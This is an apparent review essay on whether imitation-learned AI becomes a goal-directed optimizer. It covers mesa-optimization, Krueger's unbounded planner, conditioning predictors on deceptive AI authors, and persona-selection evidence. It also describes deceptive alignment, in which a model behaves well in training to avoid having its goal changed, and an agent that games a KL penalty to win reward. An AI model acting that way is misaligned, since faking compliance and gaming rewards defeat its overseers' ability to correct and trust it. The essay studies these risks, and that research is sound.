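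The other difference appears when the training record leaves the teacher's goal uncertain. The record from the original corridor is equally consistent with a teacher that seeks the coin and one that seeks the right-hand end. Although there was only one teacher, an ideal predictor would mix the predictions of these two theories, just as it would mix predictions for different teachers. If we move the coin to the left end and the predictor gives the theories equal probability, it will step left half the time. A student that simply seeks the coin will always step left. We could tell them apart by restarting the student many times from the same cell.

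The training objective does not require the student to hedge in this way, however, because a network that represents only one theory has the same zero loss as a network that represents both. Any hedging would have to come from the way the network learns.

A student trained on games that a chess program played against itself will try to win as White when it predicts White's moves and as Black when it predicts Black's. This is weaker evidence than it might seem that the student is a neutral simulator with two opposed simulacra, because the program also switches sides when it plays itself, and few people would say that it therefore has no goal.

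The simulator view is therefore much more convincing for students trained on many agents than for students trained on one. With a single teacher, the main question is whether the student works out the consequences of its actions, and calling the process simulation does not answer it.

### Conditioning a predictor on the wrong agent

Asking a predictor for the wrong prediction can be dangerous even if the predictor has no goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people might safely use a very capable predictor, assuming developers have built one. Users steer such a model by conditioning, which means giving it some observations and asking what would come next. The model infers the hidden causes most likely to have produced the observations, then uses them to predict what follows.

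However, impressive observations suggest unusual causes. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 would almost certainly have come from exceptional human players, while by 2022 it would have come from a computer. Suppose a model estimates that humans write 1,000 research reports for every one that an AI writes, but that an AI is 10,000 times more likely to produce a brilliant solution to some hard problem. If we ask the model to continue a report containing such a solution, the odds are about 10 to 1 that it will predict an AI author.

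A model that only simulates a planner may simulate a hostile one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine asking a model for a complete solution to the problem of making AI safe, dated one year from now. Human researchers are unlikely to finish so soon, so the model may predict that the most likely author is a deceptive AI that wrote the document to manipulate its readers. It would then produce its best guess at that document. The model need not be hostile or superhuman for this to be a problem, because even a human-level attempt to write what a hostile superintelligence would write is a poor source of advice.

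Hubinger and colleagues found a mild example in GPT-3.5, which continued an article on the future of AI and ended by attributing it to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author at the top of the article instead, the model gave the name Sophia, which suggests that it had inferred AI authorship from its own prose. They caution that this version was also trained to follow instructions, which might have biased it toward calling itself an AI. A stranger problem arises if a model predicts that the text is its own output, because any continuation it writes will then be a correct prediction.

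Their main remedy is to ask the model for the work of humans in a world without advanced AI, and to train it on text labeled with its date and source so that users can specify both. But users can condition only on observations, not directly on facts. If they supply a page that appears to come from a trusted laboratory, the model may still predict as if the page were forged. Hubinger and colleagues also admit that the simplest use of the method helps least where people need it most, because predicting a future is fairly safe only if hostile AIs are unlikely to exist in it.

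A student that has modeled only one teacher avoids this failure, because no input can make it more likely to simulate another agent. But users also cannot ask it to simulate someone better than the people in the data, and the chance to do so is what makes conditioning attractive.

### Whether AI assistants are still simulators

Most people use only assistants, which are base models that developers have trained further on the kinds of responses they prefer. Shanahan and colleagues warned that the distinction between simulator and simulacra might break down during this post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, have since argued that it largely survives. In their account, a base model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Where is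 the Mind?* (2026) describes the result as a shift in weight that privileges the Assistant but leaves the other personas available. In the mixture formula, P(agent | history) then assigns most of the probability to a single agent.

If this is right, a model should treat each training example as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, which would explain some odd results that Marks and colleagues collect. Models trained to slip security flaws into code also express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations, but not if the training prompts openly ask for flawed code. Models trained to use archaic bird names start to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), the training data consists only of third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant appears in none of them. When friendly, helpful characters in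 the stories talk about crows in response to a trigger, the Assistant picks up the habit. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary, reports that the company's assistant, Claude, once told employees that it would deliver snacks in person while wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

In a discussion of *the persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if the models had stayed friendly, supporters could have said the theory predicted that too. A defender answered that the training examples insert flaws for no apparent reason, which careless programmers seldom do. The commenter did not accept this but conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away. The objection seems fair for the insecure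 code, where both explanations sound plausible in advance. The crow stories are better evidence, because it is hard to see why they would affect the Assistant at all unless the model represents it as something like another character.

Marks and colleagues are less sure whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in the system. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. They also describe a middle possibility, in which a simple mechanism switches between personas in a way that serves a goal none of the personas has. For example, a model trained to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics could learn to play a liar. It could instead switch to a persona whose knowledge stops in 2020, and the system would then mislead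 the user without any persona lying.

Some evidence favors the view that the network simulates a planner without having goals of its own. Given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the request as a fragment of a computer file and continued the file, much as a base model would. If the network had its own goals, some sign of them would presumably have remained outside the chat format.

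A coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues provides evidence against this view. They wrote a user's message in which a coin decides between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes (a probability puzzle about dice) and one that it dislikes (planning to poison a city's water), then had the model continue the message from just before the result. It wrote "heads", which selected the dice, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect held across many variations, while the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. A neutral simulator would have no basis for predicting that a user's coin favors the Assistant. Marks and colleagues conclude that post-trained models are not purely predictive, though they can't tell whether the model itself has acquired preferences, predicts that stories will turn out as the Assistant would like, or gives other characters some of the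 Assistant's traits.

Other work also finds that post-training changes the simulator. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five conversation datasets. A model that predicts human speech well should assign people's real replies about the same probability as the replies it generates itself. The base models came close to this, but the tuned versions, which were instructed to play the user, assigned far higher probability to their own replies. Tuning had made them worse at simulating anyone other than the Assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models, unlike base models, can recognize when they are generating text themselves, and argues that they are recognizing the Assistant.

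Marks and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior without any personas to draw on, since networks have learned superhuman chess and Go from random starting weights. They expect much more post-training to make this more likely, although they did not find their theory any less useful in 2025, when such training grew substantially. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion expects the Assistant to persist while heavy training distorts its goals, and thinks the distinction between the Assistant and the model will break down in the process. Such a model would be much like the student of a single teacher, with one character and no separate simulator behind it.

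## The view that the student may become an optimizer with a different goal

A student with only one character could plan well and still have the wrong goal, like the planner in the corridor that headed for the right-hand end instead of the coin. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the standard account of how this might happen. They call a trained model a mesa-optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because a mesa-optimizer is one level below the training process that produced it.

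The definition of an optimizer depends on how a system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching for a way to do so. Most of the paper's examples come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize reward. Behavioral cloning trains the student to agree with the teacher, and this difference strengthens some of the paper's arguments and weakens others.

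### When training favors a learned optimizer

Training can search for good rules of thumb and store them in the network, or it can build a network that searches for a good action each time it acts. Hubinger and colleagues expect built-in search to win when the task is varied, and they illustrate this with a simple model. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit cuts the remaining options in half. Training can supply P bits in total. The environment contains N situations that each need a completely different policy, and it costs f(x) bits of training to build a network that can supply x bits of its own whenever it acts. Each situation then receives

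(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Suppose P is 100,000, and that a network able to supply 20 bits, enough to pick one option from about a million, costs 20,000 bits to build. With 100 situations, stored rules alone provide 1,000 bits for each, while the searching network manages only 820. With 10,000 situations, stored rules provide 10 bits each and the searching network provides 28. The two break even at 1,000 situations.

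The model overstates the advantage of search when situations have a lot in common, because one stored rule can then serve many of them. Chess positions vary widely, for example, but "don't leave the queen undefended" applies to most. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model's assumptions are questionable, but in 2019 they thought an ordinary network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well.

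A bias toward simple solutions could have the same effect. The list of turns that solves one long maze may be longer than a general method for solving mazes, so a learner with a strong enough bias toward simplicity might find the general method after seeing a single maze. Human data may also contribute, because people plan, and a network that has the machinery to predict their plans might reuse it to make its own. This is close to the argument that predicting a planner requires planning, and it applies to cloning more directly than anything else in the paper.

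Training may also favor stored rules over search. It adjusts a network in small steps, each of which usually has to improve the score, and a partial search algorithm may not improve it. A network with little time to answer also does better with precomputed results. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. Memory that carries intermediate results between steps would ease the time limit, though, and a larger network has more room for a search. The network has less need to learn a search if the designers write one into the system by hand.

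### Why the learned goal can differ

As in the corridor, training selects a network only for its outputs, so the network could end up with any goal that produces the right outputs. On the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hubinger gives the example of a model that learns to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the end. In a larger maze with the arrow in the middle, the model might go to the end or to the arrow, depending on which internal solutions training tends to produce.

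The learning process may well favor a proxy, meaning a different goal that correlates with the intended one during training. Many goals fit the training data, so the simplest of them is probably a proxy. A proxy can also require less computation. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but it gave them a liking for food and company and a dislike of pain. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pressure to answer quickly discourages search, but in a network that does search, it favors a proxy.

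A student trained to imitate a chess teacher might learn to search for moves that win material, since winning material usually helps to win the game. It would then mispredict the teacher's sacrifices, and training would correct it. Cloning is stricter than reinforcement learning in this respect, because it corrects the student at every recorded move instead of waiting for the result. But if a proxy goal leads to the same move as the teacher's goal in every recorded position, training won't correct the proxy.

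### Planners that lose their limits

David Krueger had applied similar reasoning to cloning a few months before the mesa-optimization paper appeared. The argument in Krueger (2019), *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, has three steps:

1. A flexible model that favors simple solutions and learns to imitate human decisions should acquire a good approximation of the process behind them, which involves planning.
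2. The model probably won't learn exactly the right process.
3. It may therefore become a planner with a different goal, which is likely to have dangerous subgoals.

Krueger gives the example of a human who plans only a limited number of steps ahead, or whose utility (a score for how good an outcome is) has an upper bound. The student might learn to plan without learning the limit. The argument applies to any teacher that plans over a long period, human or not.

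Suppose a teacher gathers one piece of fruit per step and cares only about how much it will gather in the next ten steps. It can instead spend d steps planting an orchard, gathering nothing in that time, and the orchard then yields three pieces per step. Over ten steps, gathering brings in 10 pieces and planting brings in 3 × (10 − d), so the teacher plants only when d is 6 or less. The student has learned the same calculation without the ten-step limit, so it adds up the fruit from all 10,000 steps it will run for. Gathering for that long would bring in 10,000 pieces.

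| Steps needed to plant | Fruit from planting within 10 steps | Teacher | Fruit from planting within 10,000 steps | Student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 18 | plants | 29,988 | plants |
| 6 | 12 | plants | 29,982 | plants |
| 7 | 9 | gathers | 29,979 | plants |
| 1,000 | 0 | gathers | 27,000 | plants |

If every orchard in the record takes six steps or fewer, the student matches the teacher perfectly and its loss is zero. Their behavior differs only on longer projects. In the last row, the student gives up 1,000 steps of income to acquire something that will bring a return later, which its teacher would never do.

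A teacher that discounts the future gives the same result without a sharp cutoff. If it values each step's fruit at 90% of the previous step's, it will give up one piece now for 100 pieces later only if the wait is 43 steps or less. A student that learned 99% instead of 90% would wait up to 458 steps, and one that didn't discount at all would wait any number of steps. The student can also fail to learn a limit on utility. A teacher that has no use for more than 100 pieces prefers a certain 100 to an even chance of 300 or nothing. A student without that limit takes the gamble, because it yields 150 pieces on average. If no option in the record offers more than 100 pieces, the teacher's recorded choices are the same as they would be without the limit.

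Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, respond to Krueger and to five other arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would cause human extinction. They recast Krueger's argument as the claim that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so the learner may adopt the former and act on it. They first reply that the learner has to account for all its data, and it would be cumbersome to suppose that people act like humans in most contexts and like perfect optimizers in a few. They also argue that optimal behavior, if it involves taking over the world to ensure success, looks nothing like even the most painstaking human effort, and that an advanced learner will probably make a small change to an explanation if it improves the fit.

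This reply is strong wherever the record contains choices that reveal the limit, because an ideal learner would need very few of them to learn it. Suppose that adding "stop at ten steps" makes the student's rule 10 bits longer, and that without it the student gives only a 1% probability to the teacher's refusal to plant a seven-step orchard. Each refusal then adds about 6.6 bits of prediction error under the shorter rule, so two refusals add more than the 10 bits needed to include the limit.

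But it would need some, because perfect accuracy does not favor the teacher's rule over the student's when every orchard takes six steps or fewer. Cohen and Hutter can reasonably expect a broad record of human life to include many people passing up profitable long projects, but a narrow record of one teacher may include none. They also doubt that anyone could assemble a record of only optimal actions, since humans generally can't recognize them. That reply depends on the teacher being human. Computers can already play chess endings with few pieces perfectly, and a student could learn from that play alone.

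In a similar forum exchange, Krueger explained that the worry was superhuman planning, which is presumably simpler than human planning. A commenter replied that imitating humans should produce a "weak, conservative, lazy, impact-sensitive mesa-optimizer", because that is what humans are. The commenter also argued that a Bayesian predictor would immediately rule out any powerful planner that would have taken over the world, since the recorded human did not. By this argument, the predictor might keep a planner with a slightly wrong goal, but not a dangerously powerful one.

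Krueger called this "a very good argument" but questioned whether neural networks learn like that. They might learn in sudden insights, discovering planning first and the limits of human planning later, with a dangerous period in between. During ordinary cloning, however, the training process only compares the student's outputs with the record, and nobody carries them out. The dangerous period would therefore matter only if training ended too early or the record lacked the corrections.

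Another commenter on the original essay argued that a student that violently seized control of a laboratory would be easy to tell apart from its human teacher, and expected subtler failures. Krueger did not expect developers to make imitators indistinguishable from humans in the coming decades, and was asking what might go wrong with the systems they would actually build. The essay lists some reasons for doubt. The student may lack information the human used to make choices, and so may learn something very different. Its mistakes may be fairly harmless, or designers could choose a type of model that cannot plan.

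Hubinger and colleagues later wrote in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to make a model more capable than the people it imitates. This is an argument against expecting a student to suddenly plan far better than its teacher. It is a weaker argument against the orchard planter, whose only advantage is that it cares about a longer period.

### Where the optimizer comes from

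A student that has become an optimizer might seek the coin, as its teacher does. It might instead seek accurate predictions, because training rewards them. Or it might have a goal unrelated to either, such as visiting cell 3 as often as possible, and predict the teacher only because this helps it reach cell 3 later.

These goals would lead to different behavior. As with the overlooked knight fork, the coin seeker would take a shortcut that its teacher always misses, while the prediction seeker would follow the teacher's longer route. If pulling a lever would lock the teacher into a routine and make its next thousand steps easy to predict, only the prediction seeker would have a reason to pull it for that effect alone. A simulator in janus's sense would not pull it, because it predicts well without choosing actions to make its predictions more accurate. The student that cares about cell 3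 might do any of these things, depending on what it expects each to lead to.

In a forum debate about training AI on records of human thought, one participant held that enough of this training yields a powerful mesa-optimizer that works out how to imitate people. Another participant, apparently Christiano, replied that an optimizer can be upstream or downstream of the imitation. An upstream optimizer produces the imitation by optimizing, while a downstream one optimizes because it is imitating something that does. The prediction seeker and the student that cares about cell 3 are upstream. The coin seeker is downstream, and so is Krueger's planner without limits, which results from copying a planner imperfectly.

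The reply argued that the language models of the time were clearly imitators first. It was much easier to get them to solve a problem by having them imitate a person solving it than by having them predict some other human behavior that depended on the solution. Each stronger model that still behaved this way was weak evidence that upstream optimizers would arrive later than expected. This evidence is harder to collect from current assistants because developers also train them with reinforcement learning.

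Another participant thought training would eventually favor upstream optimizers. A full description of a human brain takes a lot of information, but brains have their properties for reasons, such as the pressure on our ancestors to save energy. A student that could infer those properties from facts about the wider world would need a much shorter description than one that stored them directly. On this view, such inference requires an agent, and the shift to upstream optimizers should come before AI can do anything that depends on it.

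A critic answered that very simple methods of inference are slow, and that a network can use far less computation when it runs than its developers used to train it. The reply was that ordinary training doesn't reward speed, as long as the method fits inside the network. The same disagreement about short programs and limited time was a problem for the planning view, and neither side had a measurement to settle it.

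A system that imitates an optimizer is still an optimizer, and someone else found the distinction between downstream and upstream optimizers needlessly confusing for that reason. But an optimizer's origin affects its likely goal. A downstream optimizer gets its goal from the teacher, perhaps with errors, while an upstream one could have any goal that good predictions happen to serve.

### Planning routines inside a predictor

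In 2008, Yudkowsky gave an argument for an upstream optimizer that Cohen and Hutter call the attention director. Excellent prediction sometimes requires deciding what to think about. Those decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction, and controlling humanity would help with most goals by making more resources available. The part of the student that directs its attention might realize this and try to take control.

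Cohen and Hutter reply that this part of the student would have no reason to believe that it can affect the outside world. To choose well, it needs a model of what its choices do, and in the simplest adequate model they affect only a calculation that ends when the prediction appears. A model in which its choices also affect Earth needs an extra component connecting every possible choice to the state of a particular computer, and no past choice has provided evidence for that connection. A good predictor of humans may already have information about Earth and the computers on it, but Cohen and Hutter argue that this information covers at most what the attention director actually does, while planning requires information about what would happen if it did something else.

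This rebuttal applies whether or not the teacher is human. It fits cloning from a fixed record very well, since each prediction is scored separately and does not affect what comes later. It is less secure when the student's outputs affect its later inputs, as when a language model's earlier words become part of its input or a robot's sensors record a room it has just rearranged. The simplest model of those inputs might well include the outputs' effects outside the calculation. Still, the student's goal would also have to depend on those effects, and a goal of predicting the next action accurately does not obviously do so.

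Yudkowsky made the related claim in 2023 that a system that can simulate a human working out how to achieve something must contain the ability to work it out. Cohen and Hutter build an argument from this, which they call the rational subroutine, and they think it overlooks what a planning routine needs. Such a routine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what they do, and returns a plan. If it plans how to manufacture computers by sending emails, no computers will appear unless something sends the emails. The routine would be dangerous in itself if its available actions were changes to the memory of the machine it runs on, because returning the plan would then carry it out. But predicting a human gives the student no reason to set the routine that problem.

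This seems right as an answer to the idea that any planner inside a predictor will escape it and pursue its own goals, but it does not show that the student as a whole lacks a goal. When deployed, a cloned chess player's output moves a piece, and a cloned robot's output moves an arm. If the student predicts its teacher by giving a planning routine the teacher's goal and available actions, deployment supplies the missing link between the routine's plans and actions in the world. The whole system will then pursue whatever goal it passes to the routine, even a mistaken one, which is all that Krueger's planner without limits requires.

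Cohen and Hutter add that a student predicting people needs to plan only in the slightly lazy way that people do. This again assumes a human teacher, and a student that imitates humans could still be harmful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that humans are agents with goals and are not always benign, and that an imitator could act on those goals with far greater speed and reach than the people it learned from.

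### Deceptive alignment in an imitator

The student whose goal concerns cell 3 raises the most serious worry, because it could match the teacher perfectly until training ends. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Their example is a model that crosses a small grid five times, and training can change it only after each of the first two runs. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B on the first run, training replaces its goal, and it never goes there again. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B on the last three.

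For this to happen, the model must have a goal that extends beyond the next change to its weights, know roughly what training selects for, and expect the threat of being changed to pass. Hubinger and colleagues think a long-lasting goal is most likely when training calls for one, for example when actions have permanent effects from one run to the next. Cloning from a fixed record does not call for one, but a student could pick up such a goal from a teacher that has one, or from a teacher whose time limit it fails to learn.

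Cohen and Hutter object that the published examples of deceptive alignment concern reinforcement learning and do not automatically apply to imitators. They also argue that a deceptive student would need beliefs that do not help it predict the teacher: that it runs on a machine on Earth, that its outputs during training alter its weights, and that its outputs after training will affect the world. The student could predict the teacher just as well if it modeled only the present calculation and had no idea which thing in the world it was.

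That is convincing for a student that has seen only chess positions. But a language model is trained on a lot of text about how developers train and deploy language models, and Hubinger and colleagues expected advanced systems to learn about their situation from this kind of information. The model would still have to apply the information to itself. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* reported that base models fail to recognize when they are generating text, which suggests that imitation alone has done little to teach models to do this.

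The other objection is that training would gradually remove the deceptive part of the network. One component must calculate what the teacher would do, and the scheming component must approve the answer every time, which Cohen and Hutter point out requires no computation. Since the scheming does not improve accuracy, training should repurpose its weights for better prediction, and the schemer cannot prevent this because approval is its only safe choice. If both components share the same weights, they expect the scheming to fade through disuse, much as a network trained to recognize both pictures and music would get worse at music if it were then trained only on pictures.

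Hubinger and colleagues expect nearly the opposite. Once a deceptive model does whatever training demands, its goal hardly affects its outputs, so training puts little pressure on the goal to change. The goal may then become fixed, apart from random drift and any pressure toward simplicity. The strength of the erosion depends on how much the student still has to learn. While the student predicts poorly, training can improve its predictions by repurposing idle weights. Once it matches the teacher's frequencies, the adjustments cancel out on average, and only drift and pressure toward simplicity can remove the schemer. Removal would be even harder if the student used one planning routine for both the teacher's goal and its own, because training for accurate prediction would preserve that routine.

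Cohen and Hutter do not consider their argument conclusive, since it depends on the network's design. They have at least shown that a deceptive imitator needs more special assumptions than a deceptive reinforcement learner. However, this result applies only to pure imitation, and most deployed language models also undergo reinforcement learning. Developers try to keep that training safe by penalizing departures from the original imitator. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that this penalty does not reliably constrain a capable agent when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor.

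## The view that an imitator stays within its teacher's conduct

Besides answering other people's risk arguments, Cohen and Hutter gave a direct reason to expect an advanced imitator of humans to be safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept human extinction. A student that did both would be a terrible imitation, easy for anyone to distinguish from a person. Training pushes the student to become indistinguishable from its teacher, so a more advanced student should be less likely to make such a mistake.

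If this is right, greater ability helps a reward maximizer find strategies that its designers did not foresee, but it helps an imitator predict what the teacher would do. Cohen and Hutter therefore think that anyone who expects imitation to lead to disaster must justify with great care every step by which it would happen.

A very good but imperfect imitator might still do something disastrous that its teacher never does, because training is less reliable at removing errors that add little to the loss. Suppose the teacher does the same safe thing at every step, while the student gives a disastrous action a probability of 1 in 10,000. This error adds only 0.0001 to the average cloning loss, so training might easily leave it in place. Over 10,000 steps, the student would have a 63% chance of taking the disastrous action at least once.

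The appeal to history is also weaker than it seems, because nobody has been able to take over the world, so we have no examples of people who could have done it and declined. Many people have taken whatever power they could get. A student with ordinary human abilities would be equally unable to take over, but then we would be relying partly on its weakness, which might not last. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* suggests running a faithful simulation of a human faster as technology improves, to get a trustworthy researcher of effectively superhuman ability. The extra speed could also put the student in positions that no human has occupied. The claim that few people would accept extinction holds up better, because it concerns what people want.

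### A student that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove that a student can stay close to its teacher even in an environment that never restarts. Earlier theory assumed many separate attempts, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. Their student gets one attempt, starts out knowing nothing about the teacher, and learns while it acts:

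1. The student starts with a list of possible teachers, each of which is a complete policy with a starting weight. The list could contain every program that runs fast enough, with more weight on shorter programs.
2. Whenever the real teacher acts, the student updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which favors the policies that gave the action a high probability.
3. It ranks the policies by weight and keeps the plausible ones. A policy counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the policies above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
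4. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any plausible policy gives, and takes the action with that probability.
5. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the student asks the teacher to act.

Suppose three policies are still plausible in the corridor:

| | Step right | Step left | Stay put | Ask the teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
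| Possible teacher A | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Possible teacher B | 80% | 15% | 5% | – |
| Possible teacher C | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| Student | 60% | 10% | 0% | 30% |

The student never stays put unaided, because one plausible teacher would never do so. As long as the real teacher is among the plausible ones, the student cannot be more likely to choose an action unaided than the real teacher would be to choose it.

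Asking makes some actions slightly more likely. If the student asks with probability θ, each action's total probability is at most (1 + θ) times the teacher's. With a 1% chance of asking at each of 100 steps, any sequence of events is at most 1.01¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7) times as likely as if the teacher had acted throughout.

The main theorem limits how often the student asks. Let A be the number of available actions and w the real teacher's starting weight. Then

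E[ Σ θ³ ] ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where the sum runs over all time. Asking must become rarer for this sum to stay finite, though it need never stop. A chance of asking that shrank in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, would satisfy the bound and still produce an unlimited number of questions.

A second theorem shows that the real teacher remains plausible forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. Designers can bring this probability as close to 1 as they like by lowering α, but the limit on questions then rises steeply. With two actions, a starting weight w of 1 in 100 and an α of 1 in 1,000, the probability is at least 90%. The right-hand side of the bound is then about 4.8 trillion, which would allow the student to ask at every one of its first 4.8 trillion steps.

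The student can do far better in practice. In a toy example, it learns to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. It starts with about half a million possible teachers. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the teacher an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation in only about three-eighths of the steps, and the student asked in about 4% of those.

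Cohen and colleagues also limit how likely the student is to cause an event that the teacher would probably not have caused. This is harder to prove, because the event might happen mainly in unusual runs where the student asks a great deal. Write s for the right-hand side of the bound on asking. If the student brings about an event within t steps with probability p, and the teacher would have done so with probability q, their proof implies

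q ≥ p × exp( −(t²s / p)^(1/3) ),

counting only runs in which the real teacher remains plausible. If the teacher would never cause the event, q is zero and p must be zero too. The guarantee is very weak for events that are merely unlikely. Even if s were only 1,000, we could be sure that the student's chance of causing a disaster within 100 steps was below 1% only if the teacher's chance was below about 1 in 10⁴³⁶.

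### What ordinary cloning lacks

These theorems assume that the real teacher is on the student's list and that α is well below the real teacher's starting weight, which designers would have to estimate. The limit on unlikely events also assumes that neither the environment nor the teacher reacts to who chose an action. The teacher must also remain available indefinitely.

Ordinary cloning lacks most of this. The student learns from a finished record, so it can't ask the teacher what to do. Training produces one network instead of a weighted list of rivals, and the probabilities it gives the available actions must add up to 100%, even in an unfamiliar situation. A substitute that needs less computation is to train several networks and defer to the teacher when the networks disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment in which this made an imitator more robust. But networks trained on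 the same record can share a mistake. If they had all learned to go right in the corridor, they would still agree after someone moved the coin, so they wouldn't defer to the teacher.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post announcing the result, presents it as a way to limit what a mesa-optimizer could accomplish. A scheming policy on the student's list can do harm only by departing from what the real teacher would do. That departure creates a disagreement among the policies on the list, which causes the student to query the teacher.

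One commenter described a case in which the student would have to ask too often. There are N possible teachers, only one of them real, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. The false teachers disagree with the real one in such a way that the student can't safely skip any question, so the number of questions grows in proportion to N, which could be astronomically large for a teacher as complicated as a human. The post's author found this case far-fetched because ordinary observations would quickly eliminate most false teachers. On that view, the difficult ones are those that match the real teacher perfectly until a crucial moment, and the number of questions depends on their combined weight relative to the real teacher's. The commenter thought this ratio might also be enormous, and added that training a neural network is more like picking the single best hypothesis than keeping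 a list of them.

### Imitation and consequentialism as sources of ability

Neither of these arguments explains where an imitator's abilities come from. Steven Byrnes (2026) starts from that question in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. An AI could not found successful companies or invent new sciences by acting at random, so it must have some way of finding the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two ways work in practice. In consequentialism, the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfill them. In imitation, it predicts what a skilled human would do and does the same.

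Byrnes expects consequentialist AI to be ruthless by default, meaning that it would lie, cheat and steal whenever this served its goals. Such an AI would use any available means to achieve its objective, so a rule against lying would only teach it to avoid getting caught. Imitators are not ruthless by default, because the people they imitate are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes language models' abilities almost entirely to imitation, which would explain why the models have seemed fairly benign. But Byrnes also thinks superintelligence requires consequentialism, partly because of how people continue to learn, and expects developers to keep working until they have it.

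The contrast concerns how a system gets its abilities, and a student might get consequentialism by imitation. People search for ways to achieve their goals, and if predicting a planner requires planning, a good imitator of people would also search for ways to achieve goals. Byrnes thinks social instincts make humans less ruthless. One commenter asked whether a student could learn both the planning and the restraint from human examples, and so be consequentialist in the way humans are. Byrnes's argument gives some reason to expect this from an imitator that plans, so the argument does not depend on the student having no goals.

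A commenter also pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language-model training, which should make Byrnes less confident that abilities come mostly from imitation. Byrnes had cited three papers from 2025 that play down the role of reinforcement learning, but they provide little evidence about models trained since. In reply to a similar question, Byrnes said that what matters is whether reinforcement learning has diluted the influence of human examples to irrelevance, not its share of computing power.

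When asked what would count against this view, Byrnes described three results. Byrnes would "definitely" be confused if a model trained by reinforcement alone, from random starting weights, turned out not to be ruthless. Byrnes would probably be confused by a benign model whose written reasoning no longer resembled any language, and might be confused if reinforcement-trained models gave answers that the original imitator would almost never give, however cleverly one sampled from it.

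Another commenter expected developers to mix several rewards, including some from equally capable AIs that check for deception. The commenter argued that humans evolved under similar pressure to seem like good allies, and most did not become sociopaths. Byrnes doubted the comparison because training a model against a detector can teach it to hide its thoughts.

### Staying close to the imitator

The penalty that keeps a model near the original imitator during reinforcement learning would preserve some of the safety of imitation if it worked. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that it is weak because a Bayesian imitator can't rule out much in situations that the teacher has never faced. For every theory of the teacher, another matches it on everything so far but adds, "after the first event of a certain kind, maximize reward". If the addition takes 20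 bits to describe, the altered theory starts with at least a millionth of the original's weight, and no amount of data can reduce that fraction until such an event happens.

A reward-seeking agent can wait for the event and then follow the altered theory. The penalty measures how much evidence the agent's actions give that the agent, rather than the imitator, chose them. Here that evidence totals about 20 bits however long the agent goes on maximizing reward, so a permanent change in behavior incurs roughly a one-time penalty.

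Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a schoolteacher in a written conversation, with a reward for positive-sounding replies from a pupil played by Mixtral. They tested two limits on how far the agent could depart from Mixtral over the whole conversation. Under the looser limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The pupil then said nothing either, which counted as a neutral reply and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the departure from Mixtral came at the start, because Mixtral predicts that a silence will continue once it is established.

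With the smaller allowance, the agent managed this only some of the time. That allowance permits behavior that the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 human teachers would repeatedly answer remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The agent had stayed close to the imitator while moving much farther from the people the imitator learned from. The experiment showed an agent exploiting a simple pattern that the imitator had failed to rule out, but it did not test the theory's requirement that reward-maximizing behavior be especially simple.

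The proposed remedy is to replace the ordinary imitator with the student that asks when unsure. As long as the real teacher remains a plausible hypothesis, that student is never more likely to take an action without asking than the teacher is to take it, so an agent held close to the student is held at least as close to the teacher. Nobody yet knows how to build an efficient version of this student. The remedy also prevents a harmful act only if the teacher never attempts it.

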